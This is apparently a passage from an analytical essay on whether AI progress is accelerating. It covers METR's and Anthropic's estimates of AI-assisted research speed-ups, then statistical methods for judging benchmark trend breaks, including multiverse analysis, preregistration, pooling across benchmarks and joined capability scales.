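A similar argument arose over OpenAI. On 24 November METR published an analysis showing that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training, had begun to improve faster in about March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and quickly use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. On that account, the fast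 progress would end once OpenAI had caught up. gw does not claim this is definitely true, only that METR should have included it as the explanation to beat. The evidence comes mostly from public remarks and guesses about which model was which, but the explanation makes a clear prediction that can be tested against later models.

### One speed-up per company

Records for the whole field can hide when each company sped up. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in a comment on METR's assessment posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), argues that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. OpenAI began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, and it overtook everyone else, so the field's record then rose at OpenAI's pace. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025, when its rate of improvement also roughly doubled, and it then caught up with OpenAI.

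The public ECI scores roughly support this. The table uses each company's own records and treats one model as both the end of the old trend and the start of the new one.

| Company | Shared model | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7.0, from GPT-4 | 15.6, to GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9, from Claude 3 Opus | 22.4, to Fable 5 | 1.7 |

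Both ratios are sensitive to which model ends the trend. If OpenAI's earlier trend stops at the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one month before o1-mini, its rate falls from 7.0 to 2.0 points a year and the speed-up becomes more than sevenfold. If Anthropic's later trend runs to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5, the company's speed-up falls from 1.7 to 1.4 times. The finding that Anthropic's pace stayed steady through 2024 is firmer. Its records rose by 11.1 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 13.3 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

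nostalgebraist concludes that the field has not doubled its pace twice. Two companies have each doubled their pace once, at different times, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from large-scale training of reasoning models, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. In that case there would be no reason to expect another doubling soon.

Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before its pace changed, which counts against this reading. nostalgebraist could answer that the scale of the training is what matters, and that Anthropic may have scaled it up later. METR's view is compatible with part of the argument, since METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace up since then, and the evidence on that point is among the material that Anthropic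 redacted.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the revenue of AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over that time OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. Benchmark records can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one. The record then bends at the date of the overtaking, though the faster company may have changed its pace much earlier or not at all.

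Comparing companies can also count against METR. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large gain too, since its models are not far behind. According to OpenAI's figures, its researchers use about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. That is a reason for some doubt, but researchers can make faster progress by choosing better experiments without running more of them.

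### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models, includes a comparison with past progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

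People with access to similar evidence have disagreed about whether Anthropic has passed that threshold. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

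METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that condition.

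The main estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so no statistical test can settle whether the true figure is above 2. The choice of prior trend could settle this, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR's baseline is an average over about 19 months. The fastest stretch within a period is at least as fast as the average, so by the policy's standard the ratio would probably be lower than 1.9. It could be higher only if AI was already contributing so much by 2024 or 2025 that some of those months don't count as a baseline.

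How much lower depends on what "sustained" means. On the public ECI, Anthropic's records rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which puts the threshold, twice that rate, at about 26 points a year. But for eight months within that period, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they rose by 17.3 points a year. If eight months counts as sustained, the threshold is about 35. The later rate of 22.4 points a year is below both thresholds, at 1.7 times the 12.9-point baseline and 1.3 times the 17.3-point one.

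Accounts of METR's finding differ about the baseline. Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025, not the period since March 2024. The difference is small here because Anthropic's public records rose by 13.5 points a year over roughly those twelve months.

The length of the recent period also matters, because a one-off jump can look like a doubled rate when measured over a short enough period. Suppose Anthropic's progress had stayed at 13.6 AECI points a year except for a single jump of 5.8 points, the lead it calculated for Mythos Preview. Measured over the four months around the jump, progress would be 2.3 times as fast as before, which is above the threshold. Measured over a year, it would be 1.4 times as fast, and over two years, 1.2 times.

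## Which methods make the result depend less on the analyst's choices?

No method removes the analyst's choices of scale, shape, window and data. Some methods show how much these choices matter, some require the analyst to make them before knowing the answer, and others add data from other benchmarks. Most of these methods come from fields with much more data than a benchmark history contains.

### Reporting every reasonable specification

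A specification is one full set of choices, such as a linear trend in raw error through every record since 2010. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable options at each step, run every resulting specification and report all the results.

Steegen et al. use the example of a published finding that single women were less religious when they were most fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. The original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, and whether a woman who was dating one partner counted as single. Steegen et al. found 120 workable combinations of such choices for the first study. The published combination gave a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 gave one below 0.05. In a second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a p-value below 0.05, and the result depended heavily on how the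 analyst classified women who were dating, a choice that a clearer question about relationships would have removed.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) sorts the results of different specifications by size and plots them above a chart of the choices behind each one. It includes a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. The paper found 1,728 such specifications for testing a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant.

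They also test the whole curve at once by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, so that a name can't have any effect, and running all 1,728 specifications again. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a similar curve. Shuffling the dates of benchmark results would remove the trend as well as the jump. An analyst would have to simulate histories with steady progress instead, which is hard with only a few earlier results.

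The calculations for OpenAI's o1-mini form a small, incomplete multiverse analysis. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, ten combinations of window and series put the model between four days and two years ahead of trend, with a median of four months. Only one of the ten, the record-only series that starts with GPT-4, gives more than 0.6 years. The median is not a best estimate, because three of the ten use overlapping runs of the same few records, and adding more short windows would pull the median towards their results without adding evidence.

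The main objection to these methods is that the analyst still decides which specifications are reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that five choices with two options each give 32 specifications. If one option in each pair is clearly better, only one of the 32, or 3%, is fully justified, and the other 31 can hide a real effect.

The o1-mini jump can look highly uncertain or quite well measured, depending on which specifications the analyst excludes. Five of the ten divide the gain in the record by the rate of some other series, such as the median model, which is doubtful. Without those five, the estimates range from three months to two years. If the analyst also excludes the window that starts with GPT-4, because GPT-4 had such an unusual lead, the range narrows to between three and four months.

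Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend combining options freely only when there is a good argument that they are equivalent. If one option is better, the analyst should use it, and if nobody knows whether one is better, the analysis is exploratory. By that standard, a multiverse for AlexNet shouldn't give raw error the same weight as log error, since AI Impacts had a good argument against using raw error. But Short et al. (2026) note in *Multicurious* that although researchers can often defend their choices, they rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them.

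Another remedy is to let other people supply the specifications, which *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes because a single analyst can still add or omit them selectively. This would probably help with benchmarks too, although experts who all know a famous result may share the same bias. Simonsohn and his co-authors accept that their method won't end disputes about which specifications to run, but it can show whether two analysts disagree about which ones are valid or merely reported different results from the same set.

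### TasteVal's sensitivity checks

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a good example of such checks on an AI trend. It measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight research tasks. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a score divided by the computing time a model needs to reach the same score, so a model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much as the expert. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3.

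The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn found the breakpoint by searching through the models' release dates. They corrected for the search by repeating it on 3,000 simulated histories with no change of pace, and fewer than one in a thousand produced a break that strong.

They then varied the analysis one choice at a time. For example, they dropped the two newest models, changed how they compared old models with new ones, and fitted a single bent line instead of two separate lines. For each variation they resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times, and usually searched for the breakpoint again each time. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. At least 91% of resamples showed a significant break in every variation except the one without the two newest models, where 82%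 did.

Varying one choice at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. Still, the range of 2.5 to 3.0 months is much narrower than the 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, so for this estimate the differences between a handful of tasks matter more than the choices Jaffe and Sherburn tested.

These checks cover the new rate, but the size of a jump also depends on the old one. After a year of doubling every 3.0 months, models would be 3.7 years ahead of the old trend, because those four doublings would have taken 4.7 years at the old rate. But only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before the break, and the 95% interval for the old doubling time runs from 6.6 to 54 months. Across that interval, the lead ranges from 1.2 to 17 years.

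Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each model's final result was, regardless of how much computing time it took. On this measure, the strongest candidate for a break was again in December 2025, but it was not significant, because steady progress would produce a break at least that strong about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). They therefore fitted a single trend, which doubles every 14.6 months.

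Seventeen models may be too few to detect a modest change in the rate, so the p-value doesn't show that the rate stayed constant. But both measures come from the same runs of the same models, and only one shows a clear acceleration. This may be because scores tend to flatten late in a run, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The choice of what to measure affected the conclusion far more than any variation in the sensitivity checks.

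### Fixing choices in advance

Researchers can also preregister an analysis by depositing a dated plan before they see the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need with forecasts of how often people will share a post on social media. A model predicted whether a post would get at least 10 shares with almost 100% accuracy, but it explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. A researcher who tried both analyses could publish the first result and leave out the second.

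Their template has the researcher register twice. Before fitting any model, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the data, any exclusions or transformations, the measure of success and the simpler methods to beat. The second registration comes after choosing a model but before testing it on unseen data. For a benchmark, that would be after the analyst has chosen a trend and before the next result appears.

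A useful plan for measuring a jump would specify the benchmark and its version, the scale, the curve, the start of the window, which results to include and the source of the dates. It would also set how large a departure from the trend counts as a jump. The procedure that Anterola and colleagues propose for automated AI research would suit this approach, because a regulator could publish the measure, the baseline trend and the test before any company had a model to evaluate.

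Even a preregistered plan for analysing future results can't anticipate everything that might affect them. Developers may abandon the benchmark, its organisers may change the marking, or Epoch AI may revise old ECI scores. The plan can include rules for events like these, such as using the dataset published on a certain day.

Registration also doesn't make a choice correct. An analyst who had registered GPT-4 as the start of o1-mini's trend would have honestly reported a two-year jump. Steegen et al. point out more generally that a registered analysis is still only one of many, and that readers can't see what the others would have shown. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole specification curve, which addresses both this problem and choices made after the fact.

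Nobody can now fully preregister an analysis of AlexNet, because anyone choosing a scale today can work out how it affects the size of the jump. An analyst can partly make up for this by preregistering a single rule and applying it to many benchmarks whose histories they haven't looked at. AI Impacts' default shapes work a little like this, although its "robust" label still depends on a judgement about each case. For its comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI decided in advance which forecasts to rely on but chose the curves after progress had sped up, so this was also only a partial safeguard.

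Another substitute is a blind analysis, in which the analyst makes the choices with the data labels removed. For a benchmark, a colleague would also have to hide the result under study. This works badly for famous short histories, because a specialist who sees error rates of 28.2% and 25.8% may well know that the next one is 16.4%.

### Pooling across benchmarks

A benchmark with one or two earlier gains gives little idea of how large the next should be, but hundreds of other benchmarks can help. Erdil and Sevilla assumed that gains shrink in a similar way on all of them:

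log(size of gain number t) = a + b × log(t) + random error

Gains were measured in the log odds of an error. The number a sets the size of a benchmark's first gain, and b sets how quickly later gains shrink. The gains follow a power law, because adding b × log(t) to the logarithm of a gain multiplies the gain by t^b.

Erdil and Sevilla found this pattern in speedrunning, where the histories were long enough to show it. They used the same formula for AI but estimated its parameters from AI benchmarks alone. The average b was −0.57 for AI and −0.93 for the first 50 records in speedrunning, which means gains shrank more slowly in AI.

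In the AI model each benchmark has its own a, but all the values cluster around a common average. The estimate for one benchmark is therefore a compromise between its own gains and the general pattern. The weight on its own gains is:

weight = n × B ÷ (n × B + W)

Here n is the number of earlier gains, B is the variance of a between benchmarks, and W is the variance of gains within a benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla estimate B at 0.20 and W at 1.16. With these values, the benchmark's own history gets 15% of the weight after one earlier gain, 34% after three, and 64% after ten, so a single odd result can't move the estimate far when the history is short.

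Before AlexNet, ImageNet had one gain, of 0.12 in log odds. Given that gain, the model predicts a typical second gain of about 0.13. AlexNet's gain was 0.57, more than four times as large. But gains vary so much that the model gives a gain at least that large a probability of about one in ten. Nobody could have made this calculation in 2012, since the model uses benchmark results up to 2021.

The model also doesn't estimate how many years ahead AlexNet was, because it predicts the size of the next gain but not its date. For speedrunning, Erdil and Sevilla added a separate formula for the time between records, but they used it only on histories with at least 15 records.

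The pooled model was tested by fitting it to the first few records in each speedrunning history and predicting later improvements. The table gives the prediction errors, using a measure that penalises large errors heavily.

| Forecast | Fitted to first 3 records | Fitted to first 10 | Fitted to first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled power law | 3.29% | 3.20% | 1.27% |
| Power law fitted to each history alone | 3.54% | 3.22% | 1.25% |
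| Weighted average of recent gains | 3.79% | 3.32% | 1.28% |
| No improvement | 3.55% | 3.33% | 1.36% |

The pooled model had its clearest advantage with three records, about as many as a typical AI benchmark has. It had this advantage even though the separate fits and the weighted average could use every record up to the one they were predicting. With 30 records, the separate fits were slightly better.

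Erdil and Sevilla hid the last gain on each of 254 AI benchmarks and predicted its size. The pooled model's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. This is a weak test because every hidden result was a new record, so a forecast of no improvement was certain to be wrong. Erdil and Sevilla did not try fitting each AI benchmark separately, so the result doesn't show how much pooling helped.

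Pooling works best when the series are similar. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) predicts surface roughness for seven tools, some with very little data. Partial pooling cut the total squared error by 25% compared with a separate fit for each tool, and by 6% compared with one fit for all of them. The tools probably have more in common than a translation benchmark and an image recognition contest do, so pooling may help less with AI benchmarks.

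Pooling pulls a benchmark's expected gain towards the average. This makes the next ordinary result look like a jump if the benchmark improves faster than most, and can hide a real jump if it improves more slowly. A pooled trend is also a poor way to tell whether the pace has changed. Erdil and Sevilla left sudden changes of pace out of their model because only a few of the 25 speedrunning histories contained one.

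### Joining benchmarks onto one scale

Ho and colleagues join benchmarks into one long series, whereas pooling keeps each benchmark separate. They use the logistic model behind the ECI, in which a score depends on the gap between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty.

For example, suppose model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and model B scores 73%. On a newer benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is one unit more capable than A, and C is one unit more capable than B. C is therefore two units ahead of A, although neither benchmark tested both. But the comparison depends entirely on B's scores. If B should have scored 20% on the newer benchmark, C is 1.4 units ahead of B instead of 1.0, and the error carries over to every later model linked to A only through B.

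The 38 benchmarks provide many such links, and Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They set the scale by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, and the rate barely depended on which benchmarks they included. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate was 0.54, with 95% of the rates between 0.43 and 0.64.

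They then simulated how soon the method would detect a doubling of the rate of progress. They created artificial models and benchmarks, generated scores, and estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. They fitted a line with one breakpoint to the estimates for the leading models and reported an acceleration if the slope rose by more than a set ratio. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling two to three months after it began.

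That figure depends on several assumptions, some of which come from the example settings in their description:

- One number describes each model's ability, and every benchmark follows the same type of curve.
- The rate doubles on a single day and then stays constant.
- All developers' models speed up together.
- About 60 models a year arrive at random dates, each with scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks.
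- Benchmarks keep getting harder at a steady pace.
- Random errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with a typical size of one or two months' progress.

Real data break most of these assumptions. For example, companies choose which scores to publish, and versions of the same model share errors. Noise matters most, and when Ho and colleagues raised it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, detection took about four times as long. Their published formula adds noise to capabilities only before the speed-up. If the simulation did the same, the new rate was easier to see than it would be in practice.

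False alarms are a larger problem. In simulations with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

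On real data, the method put a breakpoint in spring 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This narrowly missed the threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The joined scale gave a much longer series, but the conclusion still depended on the choice of threshold and starting date.

Joining benchmarks also brings new choices. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, points out that the set of informative benchmarks changes as older ones saturate. A trend over several years therefore compares early models on one set of tests with recent models on another.

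### A reporting form for a jump

A short form can make a claimed jump much easier to check. The form below covers o1-mini and uses the window that starts with Claude 3 Opus.

| Item | Entry for o1-mini |
|---|---|
| Earlier points | 4 records |
| Scale and shape | ECI points, straight line |
| Window | 29 February to 20 June 2024, chosen after the result was known |
| Data included | Records only, from Epoch AI's September 2026 dataset |
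| Jump size | 0.35 years, or about four months |
| Range across specifications | 4 days to 2.0 years across ten specifications; 3 months to 2.0 years if the gain and the rate must come from the same series |
| Interval | 11 days to 19 months, from the 90% interval for Claude 3 Opus's score |

A report should state which method produced the interval, because another standard method gives a very different answer. A line of best fit through the four earlier records rises by 11.5 points a year, with a 95% interval of 9.9 to 13.1, which would put the jump between 3.3 and 5.3 months. That range looks precise only because the four scores, though uncertain, happen to lie within a tenth of a point of a straight line.
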